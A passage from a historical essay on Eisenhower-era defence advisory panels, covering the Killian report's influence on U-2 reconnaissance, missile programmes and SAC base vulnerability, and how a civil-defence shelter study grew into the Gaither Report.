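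American experts had underestimated the Soviets before the atomic test of 1949, but the high figures that officials had favoured since then could be just as wrong, and photographs could help correct errors in either direction.

In C4 the panel addressed Soviet deception. If Soviet officials knew how the United States collected intelligence, they could feed false information into those channels. The panel therefore asked for a National Intelligence Estimate of how well the country had kept its most useful techniques secret, which would suggest how much of the incoming information an enemy might be manipulating. The CIA replied that it had never made a comprehensive study of Soviet deception, but it promised to begin one and said it needed no extra staff or money.

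Within months American observers made a mistake that such a study would probably have missed. At a Soviet air show in 1955 they reported more than 30 Bison bombers, but they had seen the same ten aircraft circle out of sight and fly past again. They had counted the planes by eye, without any secret technique. Finding the error required looking at the airfields where the bombers were based.

In C10, the panel also recommended a heavy, long-term investment in human agents who might eventually supply high-level intelligence. The CIA estimated that this would take about 10 percent more case officers.

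Recommendation C8 called for an immediate programme to launch very small satellites, at a time when nobody had yet put one into orbit. The panel sensibly left large surveillance satellites until the ICBM's rocket engines were available and "extraordinary technical problems" in gathering information, sending it back and supplying power had been solved. In the long run, the panel wanted continuous coverage sharp enough to identify aircraft, trains and buildings.

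The CIA's comments on C8, from the summer of 1955, compared the first satellite to the first release of nuclear energy. CIA officials expected the country that launched it to gain "incalculable prestige". Since September 1954 they had noticed growing Soviet interest in satellites in the press and on the radio. They warned that if Moscow launched first, its propaganda would present the satellite as proof that communist science and industry were superior. They wanted a civilian body to supervise the American satellite so that it would look peaceful. Sputnik went up in October 1957 and had much the effect they had described.

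### The advisers stay on

After the report, Land's group became the core of the CIA's new Scientific Advisory Board, which also included Killian and Jerome Wiesner. People called it the Land Panel because Land chaired it for about ten years.

Killian also led a second body, the President's Board of Consultants on Foreign Intelligence Activities, which Eisenhower set up in January 1956 to oversee the intelligence agencies. General Doolittle's inquiry into the CIA had recommended a civilian committee of this kind in 1954, but nothing happened until Senator Mike Mansfield's proposal for a congressional watchdog looked likely to pass the Senate. According to Welzenbach, Dulles then revived the idea to block Mansfield's proposal. Eisenhower still seems to have taken the board seriously, and he wrote in his diary that he meant its charter to be very broad.

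Because the scientists stayed on, they could deal with problems as they came up. When Soviet radar proved better than expected, Purcell supervised research into radar-absorbing materials. But the scientists were now also judging a project they had started, and Baker had set up a small company to design its lenses.

### July 1956 and the bomber gap

Eisenhower tried two alternatives before he used the U-2. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, he offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph American military sites if American aircraft could do the same in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected this "Open Skies" plan almost at once. Then, early in 1956, the Air Force released 516 balloons with cameras to drift across the Soviet Union and China. Only 34 brought back useful pictures, and the Soviet government displayed the equipment it captured.

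The first U-2 to enter Soviet airspace took off from Wiesbaden, West Germany, on 4 July 1956 and flew over Leningrad. The next day another flew over Moscow and photographed the Fili factory, which built the Bison. When Dulles asked Bissell whether it had been wise to start with those two cities, Bissell answered that "the first is the safest". Three more flights followed by 10 July.

By then the fear of a *bomber gap*, with the Soviet Union pulling ahead in long-range bombers, had reached Congress. Early in 1956 Twining told a Senate committee that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. The Air Force put the number of Bisons at almost 100. Land had told Eisenhower that the U-2 would find and photograph the Bison fleet. The July flights covered nine long-range bomber bases, and there were no Bisons at any of them.

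The flights found no bombers at nine bases. A force of 100 should have shown up at one or more of them, though the flights had covered only the western part of the country and could not rule out bombers elsewhere. By November the CIA was issuing new figures for Bison production, and the White House used the photographs to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. It could not explain its reasons publicly, and some members of Congress, who knew nothing of the U-2, suspected that somebody had cut the estimates to save money or had inflated the earlier ones to get funding.

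The flights also showed that the U-2's promoters had underestimated Soviet radar. Land's group had told Dulles that the aircraft had a good chance of escaping detection. Supporters of high-altitude flight had long assumed that the Soviet Union still relied on American radar sets from the Second World War, but Soviet engineers had kept improving their radar. In May 1956 the CIA's scientific office concluded that Soviet radar would detect the U-2, though it probably would not track it consistently. The project's leaders took little notice. On 10 July the Soviet Union sent a protest that gave details of the first two routes, and Eisenhower stopped the flights.

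The group had been right that Soviet fighters could not reach the aircraft. Some U-2 photographs showed fighters climbing towards it, stalling and falling away. But Eisenhower had agreed to the flights partly because he expected them to go unnoticed, and he told Dulles that he had "lost enthusiasm". From then on he approved each flight personally and allowed few. In nearly four years U-2s made 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union and photographed about 15 percent of it. They found no ICBMs deployed outside the known test range, but this did not settle the later argument about a missile gap.

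### The loss of a U-2 and the first Corona pictures

Everyone involved knew that the Soviet Union would eventually be able to shoot the aircraft down. In January 1955 the CIA expected safe flights for "only a year or so". Jack Carter, the Lockheed manager who first suggested entering the competition, had made a more accurate forecast in 1953, writing that such an aircraft should avoid nearly all Soviet defences until about 1960.

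In March 1960 Air Force analysts warned the CIA that a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile would probably hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough notice. Bissell's staff carried on, partly because nothing had hit a U-2 yet. On 2 February Killian's old colleague Doolittle had pressed Eisenhower, at a meeting of the president's intelligence board, to use the flights as much as possible. Eisenhower replied that his great asset at the coming summit was his reputation for honesty. If he lost an aircraft during sincere negotiations, he said, Moscow could put it on display and ruin his effectiveness. He still went on to approve more flights.

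On 1 May 1960 a missile exploded just behind Francis Gary Powers's U-2 near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. American officials assumed that he was dead and announced that a weather aircraft had gone missing. Khrushchev let them repeat the story for several days before revealing that the pilot was alive, in Soviet custody and talking. Eisenhower took responsibility on 11 May. When the Paris summit opened five days later, Khrushchev demanded an apology and Eisenhower refused. The summit collapsed, and Eisenhower's planned visit to the Soviet Union was cancelled.

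In June 1956, Killian and Land had advised Bissell that if the Soviet Union brought down a U-2, the United States should admit to the flights and explain that it was guarding against surprise attack. Bissell put the suggestion aside and never came back to it. Admitting the truth might not have saved the summit, since Khrushchev objected to the flights themselves, but Eisenhower would not have been caught in a lie.

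Pedlow and Welzenbach, writing for the CIA, judge that the U-2 did more good than harm to U.S.-Soviet relations because it helped Eisenhower resist an expensive arms race. That judgment is uncertain because nobody can say what the Paris meeting would have achieved. Their case is strongest for the bomber gap, where U-2 photographs changed a decision about how many aircraft to buy.

By 1960 a replacement for the U-2 was nearly ready. Eisenhower had approved Corona, a secret photographic satellite run by the CIA and the Air Force, in February 1958. Welzenbach gives Killian and Land almost sole credit for the CIA's part in the satellite work. When defence officials asked for more U-2 flights in February 1959, Eisenhower wanted to keep flights to a minimum until the satellites arrived. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, objected that the satellites might take two years. Corona's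 first successful flight began eighteen months later, on 18 August 1960, three and a half months after the loss of Powers's aircraft. A CIA index in the document collection *Proyecto Corona* lists it as Mission 9009. The satellite sent its film back to earth in a capsule, which avoided the problem of transmitting pictures by radio.

Corona still fell far short of the continuous, detailed watch the panel had described in 1955. Its early pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's. In 1962, analysts studying satellite photographs of a new missile site at Tallinn, in Estonia, could not tell whether its missiles were meant to shoot down aircraft or other missiles.

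## Missiles and bomber bases: what the government did with the Killian report

The Air Force took a year to start acting on the Beacon Hill study, and nobody outside the service could hurry it. The Killian report had a better start because the NSC, in Action 1355 of March 1955, assigned every recommendation to a named agency with a deadline for its reply. An official who disliked a proposal had to refuse it in writing, and the council would see the refusal.

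The council reviewed the agencies' answers on 4 August. According to the minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, some with qualifications. They postponed a smaller group, including an early extension of the northern radar line to Greenland. They refused to reconsider defence relations with Canada or the three-mile limit, to install detection equipment at harbour entrances, or to speed up a chain of underwater listening stations. They also refused to let crews of the Nike anti-aircraft missile fire freely at any aircraft above a certain height. Nearly everything they refused or postponed concerned the defence of North America. The panel raised few objections. Robert Sprague told the council that the panel's members did not dispute the answer on the three-mile limit, and Dillon Anderson, the president's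 assistant who led the briefing, understood that they accepted the answer on Nike.

Agencies could agree to the recommendations without committing themselves to much, because the council made every promise subject to existing strategy and the ordinary budget review. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, complained that there were already too many reports and not enough people working. Eisenhower partly agreed, saying that if the staffs had too many reports to write, "things are glossed over and dished up to us". He made interim progress reports voluntary, although Arthur Flemming of the Office of Defense Mobilization warned against shelving the work of such an outstanding group. Action 1355 therefore guaranteed the panel a reply but not funding for its recommendations. The council handled the ICBM, the 1,500-mile missile and the safety of SAC's bases separately, with very different results.

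### The ICBM's priority

The Air Force was already developing an ICBM when the panel reported. Herbert York, the Defense Department's research director, later reviewed the history for the National Security Council (1960). In the early 1950s long-range missiles had the lowest priority because their guidance was poor and the warheads they could carry were too weak. Thermonuclear weapons changed that, and in 1954 one of John von Neumann's committees turned a missile study called Atlas into a development programme. The Air Force also started backup versions of all the Atlas components, which early in 1955 grew into a second ICBM, Titan. The panel's request to "formally recognize the present Air Force program" (quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation) openly endorsed other people's work.

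The endorsement still had a practical use, because the Pentagon's top rating no longer meant much. Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, described the problem to the acting secretary in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)* (1955). He wrote that the ICBM was already rated "highest priority", but that about 180 other projects reportedly were too. Clearance and approval procedures had still seriously delayed the ICBM, and cutting through some of them might save a year or more. Bowie expected this to waste some money and effort but thought the risk worth taking.

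The council took up the question on 8 September. Eisenhower was in Denver, so Vice President Richard Nixon presided. Two senators, Clinton Anderson and Henry Jackson, had written to the president demanding a crash programme, but Eisenhower had already told Nixon he did not want one. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1955), the members spent much of the meeting debating whether to tell the Secretary of Defense to pursue the ICBM with "all practicable speed", as the draft said, or "all possible speed", as some of them wanted.

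Donald Quarles, then Secretary of the Air Force, was content with the draft. He said bombers carried more destructive power than an ICBM and delivered it more accurately, so the missile was a backup. He did not expect a real ICBM before 1959. The programme would already cost billions, and he did not want to encourage people who wanted another billion to try out more ideas. The Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, thought the word "practicable" marked the difference between a sensible approach and a crash approach.

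Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting Secretary of State, argued for the stronger word on diplomatic grounds. He said nothing could do more damage to American foreign relations than the Soviet Union showing the world an ICBM first, because the alliance depended on the allies' belief that the United States could protect them. The State Department considered the missile program to be in much the same class as the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. Hoover wanted the managers to try every approach, including some that would fail.

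Von Neumann attended for the Atomic Energy Commission but spoke only for himself. He guessed that an ICBM would cost about $1 million once the manufacturer had built several, which Humphrey called relatively cheap. Shooting one down, he said, would be "horribly difficult". He said there was no evidence yet that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear warhead for its missiles, but the United States had to assume that it would within two or three years. On the disputed word, he preferred "possible" because people further down the line would have only the text, although everyone in the room knew what the council intended, whichever phrase it chose.

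The council kept the word "practicable", but it also ranked the ICBM above every other programme unless the president decided otherwise, which addressed Bowie's concern about the 180 projects. The Defense Department had to report any causes of delay, including approaches it was not exploring, and tell the council every year what it would take to finish sooner.

It is hard to say how much time this saved. The Air Force was also trying to cut the red tape, through a committee under its budget official Hyde Gillette. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile programme, was a driving force behind that committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Missile Program*. Atlas became operational in about 1959, as Quarles had predicted. By then the special rating, like the old one, had lost value as more programmes received it. In January 1958, according to the National Security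 Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting*, the programmes with "the highest priority above all others" included Atlas, Titan, Thor and Jupiter, Polaris, and a defence against missiles.

Hoover had a point about prestige. York reckoned that Atlas became available for space work two years after the comparable Soviet rocket, and that the lag had attracted much attention. But the alliance survived, and by May 1960 the head of the US Information Agency thought the United States had recovered much of the standing it lost after Sputnik.

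### The 1,500-mile missile

The panel had more influence on the shorter-range missile, though Secretary of Defense Wilson needed some persuading. York told the council that the panel had concluded the United States could have an IRBM in service sooner than an ICBM. He said Wilson had started the Thor and Jupiter programmes after reviewing this conclusion.

At the August meeting Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, argued that a 1,500-mile missile was worth more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, because American bases overseas were much closer to Soviet targets than Soviet territory was to the industrial heart of the United States. He said the missile could cancel out the advantage Moscow would gain by getting an ICBM first. He wanted a separate project for it, because it would come too slowly if the Pentagon treated it as a by-product of the ICBM.

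Wilson replied that the department had decided some years earlier not to push such a missile and was now reviewing five plans. He thought pilotless aircraft might do the job better. He also worried about starting anything new, because Congress would always vote for new projects and never end the old ones. General Nathan Twining made the more serious objection that the missile would need bases in allied countries, which the United States might not always have. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had the same doubt.

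Eisenhower agreed with Stassen that the country should use its overseas bases while it had them and push the ICBM in case it lost them. But he did not want many missiles of either kind. He said that if each side could fire a thousand a day at the other, he would want to take off for the Argentine. Stassen answered that the United States would still need missiles to keep the Soviet Union from firing first. Eisenhower accepted that, but wanted only "a few of these missiles as a threat, but not 1000 or more". He saw no purpose in preparing for a war fought with a thousand missiles, because he thought it would destroy the free government it was meant to protect.

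His argument holds up well as long as the few missiles survive a surprise attack. If an enemy can destroy them on the ground, they may deter nobody, and the government has a reason to buy more. The minutes do not record anyone raising this with him, although the panel had given much attention to the same weakness in the bomber force.

The Defense Department reported at the end of November, and Wilson started work on two missiles, Thor for use on land and Jupiter for use on land or at sea. Eisenhower later recalled that Wilson was supposed to choose between them within six months, but then asked for another year. Wilson himself still had doubts. In January 1957 he told the council that a 1,500-mile missile "did not look very valuable" unless allies agreed to provide launching sites, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

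The chemist George Kistiakowsky, who chaired a panel on ballistic missiles, reviewed the Thor and Jupiter programmes for Killian early in 1958. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, he found the two so alike that he saw very little reason to build both, yet different enough that each needed its own ground equipment, training and spare parts. He recommended keeping Thor, which was closer to production, and ending Jupiter, but the Pentagon kept both.

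Polaris came out of the plan to send Jupiter to sea. Killian and Land had privately urged a missile-firing submarine on Eisenhower, but Jupiter was poorly suited to one because it was large and burned liquid fuel, which was unsuitable aboard a submarine. York dated the change of plan to the summer of 1956. Warheads were giving more explosive power for their weight, so a missile four-tenths the size of Jupiter could carry the required payload. Solid propellants, which needed no fuelling before launch and so let a crew fire at once, were also improving. Jupiter became a land-based missile only, and Polaris took over the sea role.

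Kistiakowsky thought it was realistic to plan on having the first Polaris, with a range of about 1,000 miles, in service in 1960, though he warned of trouble with navigation and guidance. The Navy met that date. Polaris also overcame Twining's objection, because a submarine could get within range without a launching site provided by an allied government. In August 1955 the council had discussed the 1,500-mile missile almost entirely as a weapon to be based on foreign soil. The panel deserves credit for pressing for the missile and suggesting the submarine, but the Polaris design depended on advances in warheads and propellants that came after the panel's report.

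### SAC's bases

The panel called the vulnerability of SAC's aircraft on the ground "unacceptable" and said that the Pentagon's existing programmes would reduce it too slowly. It suggested that the government build more bases as an emergency programme, spread the bombers over more airfields (including civilian ones), or move anti-aircraft guns and missiles from the cities to the bomber bases. The last option would have required telling the cities about the move.

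In August the council asked for a briefing. Eisenhower wanted it to show where the force was exposed, how badly, and what the government could do about it, without much detail on types of protection. Major General R. C. Lindsay of the Air Force gave the briefing at Camp David on 8 December 1955. The minutes (National Security Council, 1955) record that Flemming asked whether any technical improvements beyond those in the briefing were possible before 1957, and Lindsay said no. Flemming then asked the same about 1962, pointing out that it was years away and that Lindsay had left out some of the panel's proposals.

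Eisenhower answered before Lindsay could. He said there was no Killian committee to describe the Russian side, and he believed the Russians had major problems of their own. He added that the country could spend only so much and had to think about staying within its budget for the next sixty years or so. Flemming tried again, asking whether money would solve the shortages of men and equipment that the Planning Board had heard about. Lindsay said that funds alone were not the main cause. Wilson said that in time both sides would be able to destroy the world, including the birds. The council then formally "noted and discussed" the briefing.

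The same process had given the ICBM a new priority, a duty to report delays and a yearly review, but SAC's bases received none of these. This was probably partly because von Neumann, the State Department and two senators backed the ICBM, while only Flemming pressed the case for the bases. The Air Force was also describing its own weakness and judging its own remedies, an arrangement Eisenhower had avoided by appointing the panel.

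SAC did have a programme for dispersing its aircraft, and construction of weapons storage sites was only slightly behind it, but the pace was slow. The U.S. Air Force's *Status Report* gave the goal as one squadron of heavy bombers, or one wing of medium bombers, on each base by the end of the 1962 fiscal year. A year before that deadline, eight bases would still hold two medium wings each. The Air Force planned to disperse the heavy bombers first "in consideration of fund limitations", so money mattered more than Lindsay had suggested, at least by the time of that report.

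Early in 1957, full dispersal was still about five years away, although the Killian panel had warned that the danger of defeat by surprise might come as early as 1958. RAND analysts concluded in 1956 that Soviet advances would more than cancel out the protection the United States was planning. SAC made its larger changes, including keeping much of the force on 15-minute alert, mostly after the Gaither panel raised the subject again. In 1959 Killian presented Eisenhower with a new panel's plea for dispersal, hardening and quick reaction "more rapidly than present plans call for". His own panel had made the same complaint four years earlier.

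### The panel's technical record

The panel did best on missiles. Its main prediction was that a long-range missile with a thermonuclear warhead would work and would come soon. Kistiakowsky reported in 1958 that progress had been faster than experts expected when the large effort began in 1953–54. Large engines were performing well, and engineers had nearly solved the problem of keeping a warhead from burning up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Guidance errors of less than a mile at 5,500 miles seemed achievable soon. Light megaton warheads, "predicted but doubted four years ago", now existed. The panel gets credit for recognising good advice, since von Neumann's committees had made most of these predictions first.

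The Killian report was more original in judging that an IRBM would be quicker to develop than an ICBM, and it was correct. Thor and Jupiter took three years to become operational, while Atlas took more than five. But because work on Atlas had started earlier, the IRBMs entered service only a little ahead of it and did less to fill a gap than Stassen had hoped.

Sprague told the council in August 1955 that missiles would not replace manned bombers, because a missile flew only once, carried a smaller warhead that used a lot of nuclear material, and was less accurate. The United States did keep its bombers, but two of his three reasons were already weakening by the time of Kistiakowsky's review.

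Aircraft propulsion was the panel's clearest failure. It recommended support for high-energy fuels made from boron compounds, which release more heat per pound than ordinary jet fuel and so were expected to extend the range of bombers. Olson, Breitwieser and Gibbons's *A Review of NACA Research Through 1954 on Boron Compounds as Fuels* describes research that the government's aeronautics laboratories had already done for the Navy. Burning boron left solid deposits that built up inside the engine and wore away the metal, and the fuel was also toxic and expensive. Time's *Cutback Casualties* reported that in 1959 the Air Force gave up its plans to produce the fuel at a $45 million plant near Niagara Falls, in the month the plant was due to deliver its first batch.

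The panel also backed a nuclear-powered aircraft, which in principle could have stayed in the air for days. The government had been working on one since 1946. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, it had spent about $1 billion by the time it ended the programme in 1961, and the aircraft was still at the research stage. The agencies had accepted both propulsion recommendations in August 1955 without recorded qualification. Action 1355 was an effective way to make departments answer the panel but a poor test of whether the panel was right, particularly when the panel told a department to continue something it already wanted to do.

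The effect of the panel's advice on air defence is harder to judge. The panel wanted the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the far north, built without waiting for technical refinements. It also favoured nuclear warheads as the main armament against bombers, and interceptors that could fight at very high altitudes. The government had decided on the radar line in October 1953, so here too the panel was urging speed on an existing project. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Defense Department, the new warning system was obsolescent before it became operational. They blame the years of delay before the 1953 decision, which supports the panel's case for speed. By 1960 the line was almost complete, but the government was already cutting back on warning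 against bombers because of the coming of the ICBM.

The panel had partly foreseen this. It asked for studies of warning and defence against ICBMs, and it pushed for ICBMs themselves, the type of weapon that would make much of its air-defence programme less useful. But it does not seem to have adjusted its spending advice accordingly. Some of the air-defence proposals that the agencies put off in 1955 probably look better because they were never built. The panel whose plea Killian passed on in 1959 thought dispersal and hardening were surer and cheaper than shooting at incoming weapons, and did not expect the Army's Nike-Zeus anti-missile system to protect the striking force before 1964 or 1965.

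The air-defence programme was based on official estimates of Soviet bomber numbers that were much too high. In 1956, when U-2 flights began to correct these estimates, RAND still assumed in its planning that Soviet long-range bombers were in series production. The Soviet Union put far more effort into forces that could strike Europe and Asia than into bombers that could reach North America. The slow dispersal of SAC therefore did less harm than the panel had feared, though nobody at Camp David in December 1955 could have known that.

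## How a study of fallout shelters became the Gaither Report

While the Air Force was slowly spreading its bombers over more bases, the government's civil defence agency wanted to protect the public directly. In December 1956 its head, Val Peterson, proposed a national shelter programme that would cost $32 billion over eight years. The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the 359th NSC Meeting* (1958) dates the proposal to 21 December, but its *Briefing Note for NSC Meeting of 10/31/57* (1957) gives 20 December. The programme would have cost about $4 billion a year, when the whole Defense Department had a ceiling of $38 billion.

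The council responded on 4 April 1957 by ordering four studies. A committee from four agencies was to compare up to five shelter programmes by cost and by the share of the population each would protect. The Council of Economic Advisers studied the effects on the economy, and the Treasury studied whether grants, loans or tax breaks would lead firms and households to build shelters. The fourth study went to the Science Advisory Committee, which set up the Security Resources Panel to do it. The interagency committee had finished by early July, but the National Security Council put off considering its report. It heard the first three studies on 31 October, a week before the fourth.

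### A wider assignment

The Security Resources Panel (1957) described its task as forming a "broad-brush opinion" of how much various active and passive measures would help civilians during and after a nuclear attack. Active measures, such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, stop the attacker, while passive measures, chiefly shelters, help people survive. The panel had to allow for new weapons and suggest which measures would do the most for their cost.

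The report adds that the panel "was also asked" to study the deterrent value of American striking forces, and the economic and political consequences of any large shift in defence programmes, but does not name who asked. The idea probably came from RAND through Gaither, who chaired its board. Robert Sprague, who later took over the panel, told the story in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986). By the time Gaither accepted the job in mid-May, RAND had finished R-290, a study led by Albert Wohlstetter on how to protect SAC. When Wohlstetter heard about the appointment, he briefed Gaither and RAND's other trustees and urged them to have the panel's assignment widened.

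He argued that if enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back, the Soviet Union would probably not attack, and nobody would need a shelter. Protecting the bombers could therefore save more lives than a shelter programme. "All of us bought this suggestion," Sprague said. He remembered the change as adding active defence to passive defence, but the council's assignment already covered both. The new element was the retaliatory force. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, still introduced the study in its original, narrow terms on 7 November, so the council may never have formally rewritten the assignment.

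Officials had talked about deterrence for years, but in an interview archived by the Boston broadcaster GBH, a speaker who appears to be Wohlstetter complained that earlier official statements had not linked it to a *second-strike capability*, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. The complaint is a little unfair to the Killian panel, whose worry about bombers on the ground came from the same idea.

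Widening the study to deterrence was reasonable, since preventing war is also a way to save lives. But Wohlstetter's argument depends on an enemy who weighs the consequences. Deterrence gives civilians less protection against a war that starts by accident, which is one reason the panel kept shelters in its programme, at a lower priority.

The panel also found that nobody had clear responsibility for air defence, so weaknesses lasted long after people had recognised them. According to the text printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), it concluded that an effective system was "unlikely within the present organization framework". It therefore proposed reorganising the Pentagon. It moved even further from its original subject when it turned to foreign policy and discussed pooling resources with allies and reassuring countries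 that had taken neither side.

After the briefing on 7 November, the council divided the panel's conclusions, apart from the costs, into 15 subjects for the agencies to study. It assigned ten to the Secretary of Defense and one to the civil defence administrator, whose agency's shelter proposal had led to the panel's work.

### The people who did the work

More than ninety people took part, counting advisers and staff, about twice as many as on the Killian panel. Gaither, who also worked for the Ford Foundation, organised the study but stepped down in September because of ill health. Sprague became director, with William Foster of the Olin Mathieson chemical company as co-director. According to the State Department, Gaither returned later as an adviser and gave Eisenhower a preliminary presentation on 4 November.

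The steering committee had more managers than Killian's. Its members included the presidents of Williams College and the Brookings Institution, a McKinsey consultant, James Perkins, a vice president of the Carnegie Corporation, and William Webster, an electric utility executive. Webster and Perkins led the group on shelters. Jerome Wiesner of MIT and Hector Skifter, who worked for an instruments company, led the one on active defence. A third group dealt with social, economic and political questions. Robert Prim of Bell Telephone Laboratories ran the quantitative work, and the panel's organisation chart pairs him with Stanley Lawwill, who worked for SAC.

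At least six of the people involved had also worked on the Killian panel:

| Person | Killian panel | Gaither panel |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Sprague | Consultant | Director from September 1957 |
| James Baxter | Steering committee | Steering committee |
| Jerome Wiesner | Led the communications group | Steering committee; co-led active defence |
| James Doolittle | Steering committee | Advisory panel |
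| James Killian | Director | Science Advisory Committee's subcommittee for the study |
| James Fisk | Deputy director | Science Advisory Committee's subcommittee for the study |

Sprague recalled in 1986 that he had been a full member of Killian's steering committee. He had also advised the NSC on continental defence between the two studies.

Many of the others were insiders too. They included Richard Bissell, who was running the U-2 for the CIA, and at least seven people from the group that evaluated weapons for the Pentagon. Three came from RAND, including the steering committee's technical adviser. Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes and Raytheon, which stood to gain from larger defence programmes, all had employees on the panel. It would be hard to staff such a study without people like these, because few others understood radar or missiles. But some of the people weighing the argument about SAC's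 vulnerability came from RAND, which had made it. That argument exposed a serious failing in the plans of the Air Force, RAND's main customer, so RAND was not simply pleading the Air Force's case.

Paul Nitze and Colonel George Lincoln, who taught at West Point, were the main drafters. Neither belonged to the steering committee, although the attendance list in another copy of the 7 November minutes (National Security Council, 1957) puts both men under that heading. Sprague remembered Nitze as an important member of the staff who came to many of the committee's morning meetings. The steering committee took full responsibility for the report, so it is too simple to credit Nitze alone with writing it, as do course notes attached to an online excerpt from Livingston and Foster's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*.

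Nitze had made a similar case in 1950 as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. He led the writing of NSC 68, which called for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. Snead (1997), in *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, concludes that the members' preconceptions shaped the panel's findings as much as the evidence did. One sentence of the report supports him. The panel wrote that it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", so it had started from that conclusion and looked for reasons to drop it. By contrast, Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense on the advisory panel, told the NSC that the evidence had forced the group to its conclusions against its own inclination. Both may be right, since members could have begun with a dark view of Soviet intentions and still have been shocked by the state of American defences.

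### Other people's studies and official figures

Early on, the panel decided that it "would not try for invention". It would look at the many studies that large, experienced groups inside and outside the military had already done, and relate them to its assignment. The working groups also questioned the people behind the studies about their assumptions and war-gaming methods. On radar warning, for instance, the panel drew on a report that a subcommittee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had presented on 30 June.

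The Killian panel had been more willing to propose new ideas, at least when it promoted the U-2. The Gaither panel's approach of reviewing studies was suited to comparing the value of different defenses. A shelter expert could not say whether the next billion dollars should go to radar, but the panel could compare the two. Such a review still depends on the quality of the studies it uses. If several of them rely on the same estimate of Soviet forces, their agreement does little to confirm that estimate.

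The panel took its Soviet figures from estimates "furnished by the Intelligence community". The Gaither Report acknowledged in a footnote that nobody could know the specific numbers precisely, but said the available data established their approximate sizes well. The panel discussed the need for what it called hard intelligence, but it trusted the existing figures more than the Killian panel had, which relied on official estimates while doubting them.

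Some members had access to particularly sensitive intelligence, though the panel's letter to Eisenhower does not name them. Bissell and Sprague knew about the U-2. In 1986 Sprague still thought the intelligence had been good enough. He said he had cared mainly about what the Soviet military effort would cost in American dollars, much less about the exact number of missiles.

### Sprague's visit to SAC

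RAND had given the panel its argument, but the members wanted to see for themselves how quickly SAC could react. According to Sprague, the whole steering committee and several others went to SAC's headquarters in Omaha, where General Curtis LeMay treated them like a visiting chamber of commerce. They complained to Cutler, who arranged a second visit for Sprague, Foster, Wiesner and Webster. Sprague thought it was on 16 September 1957.

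This time LeMay showed them a map of SAC's thirty or more bases in the United States. The map showed the number and type of bombers at each base and how long they had taken to get off the ground in a recent exercise. Sprague compared those times with the *tactical warning* SAC could expect, meaning the time between radar detecting Soviet bombers and the bombs falling. He concluded that no American bomber would get away in time.

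The record from 1957 is less absolute. According to the NSC minutes, Sprague told Eisenhower on 7 November that on a recent date, when the force was not on alert, a "relatively small number" of SAC planes could have left on an attack in time. He added that SAC had improved since then. The finding is alarming in both accounts, but minutes written at the time are more reliable than a memory 29 years old, even if the note-taker may have softened a very secret figure.

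Sprague also described a lunch on 6 November at which James Douglas, the Secretary of the Air Force, said at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague answered that those bombers could not strike back, because they would be flying to other airfields with partial crews, too little fuel to reach the enemy and no bombs. The bombs were stored at the bases they had left. LeMay told Douglas that Sprague was right.

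At Omaha, LeMay had not seemed worried. Sprague said LeMay took him alone into a room where messages were arriving from SAC planes flying around the Soviet Union and sometimes over it. LeMay said he would know if Soviet bombers were gathering for an attack, and would "knock the shit out of them before they get off the ground". When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "it's not national policy, but it's my policy."

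Wiesner remembered a different answer. According to Sprague's interviewer, Wiesner recalled LeMay saying it was his job "to make it possible for the President to change his mind", which would leave the decision with Eisenhower. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room and might be thinking of another conversation.

The general idea is well supported. *Winning armageddon*, a book about LeMay's years at SAC, describes him as advocating a first strike, but only once the enemy was clearly preparing to attack. The catalogue summary of GBH's *Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986) also mentions the discovery that the Air Force was keeping a first-strike capability despite official policy. But in *Strategic Air Command and World Peace*, a public statement for a House committee, LeMay (1956) emphasized a force so obviously powerful that no enemy would dare to act.

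Only Sprague's memory supports the claim that LeMay would have attacked without the president's order. The September date is also a problem, because by then LeMay no longer commanded the bombers he was talking about. He had handed SAC over to General Thomas Power at the start of July and become the Air Force's vice chief of staff. He could have come back to Omaha to brief the visitors, or Sprague could have mixed up two occasions.

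LeMay and Sprague largely agreed on how fast American bombers could take off, but not on how much warning they would get. LeMay expected his own intelligence to warn him while Soviet bombers were still on the ground, while Sprague assumed that the first warning would come from radar. The Killian panel had advised planning for both possibilities. The American force was in great danger if it had only radar warning. The earlier warning LeMay expected would make it fairly safe, provided that someone ordered it to strike first.

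Sprague said he was amazed by the remark but also relieved, and that he told nobody about it, so the full panel had no chance to consider whether a force that planned to shoot first might make a crisis more dangerous. Not every senior member had seen the evidence on takeoff times. John McCloy, a banker on the advisory panel, told the NSC that he had not been to SAC and was taking the word of those who had.

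In a letter of 21 October to the Air Force chief of staff, the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (1957) reported that SAC had already gone on alert on 1 October, with 129 bombers carrying 138 weapons. The alert began about two weeks after Sprague's visit, probably too soon for the visit to have caused it. The panel itself called the alert "SAC's" concept and asked the command to carry it out promptly.

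### Sputnik and the final text

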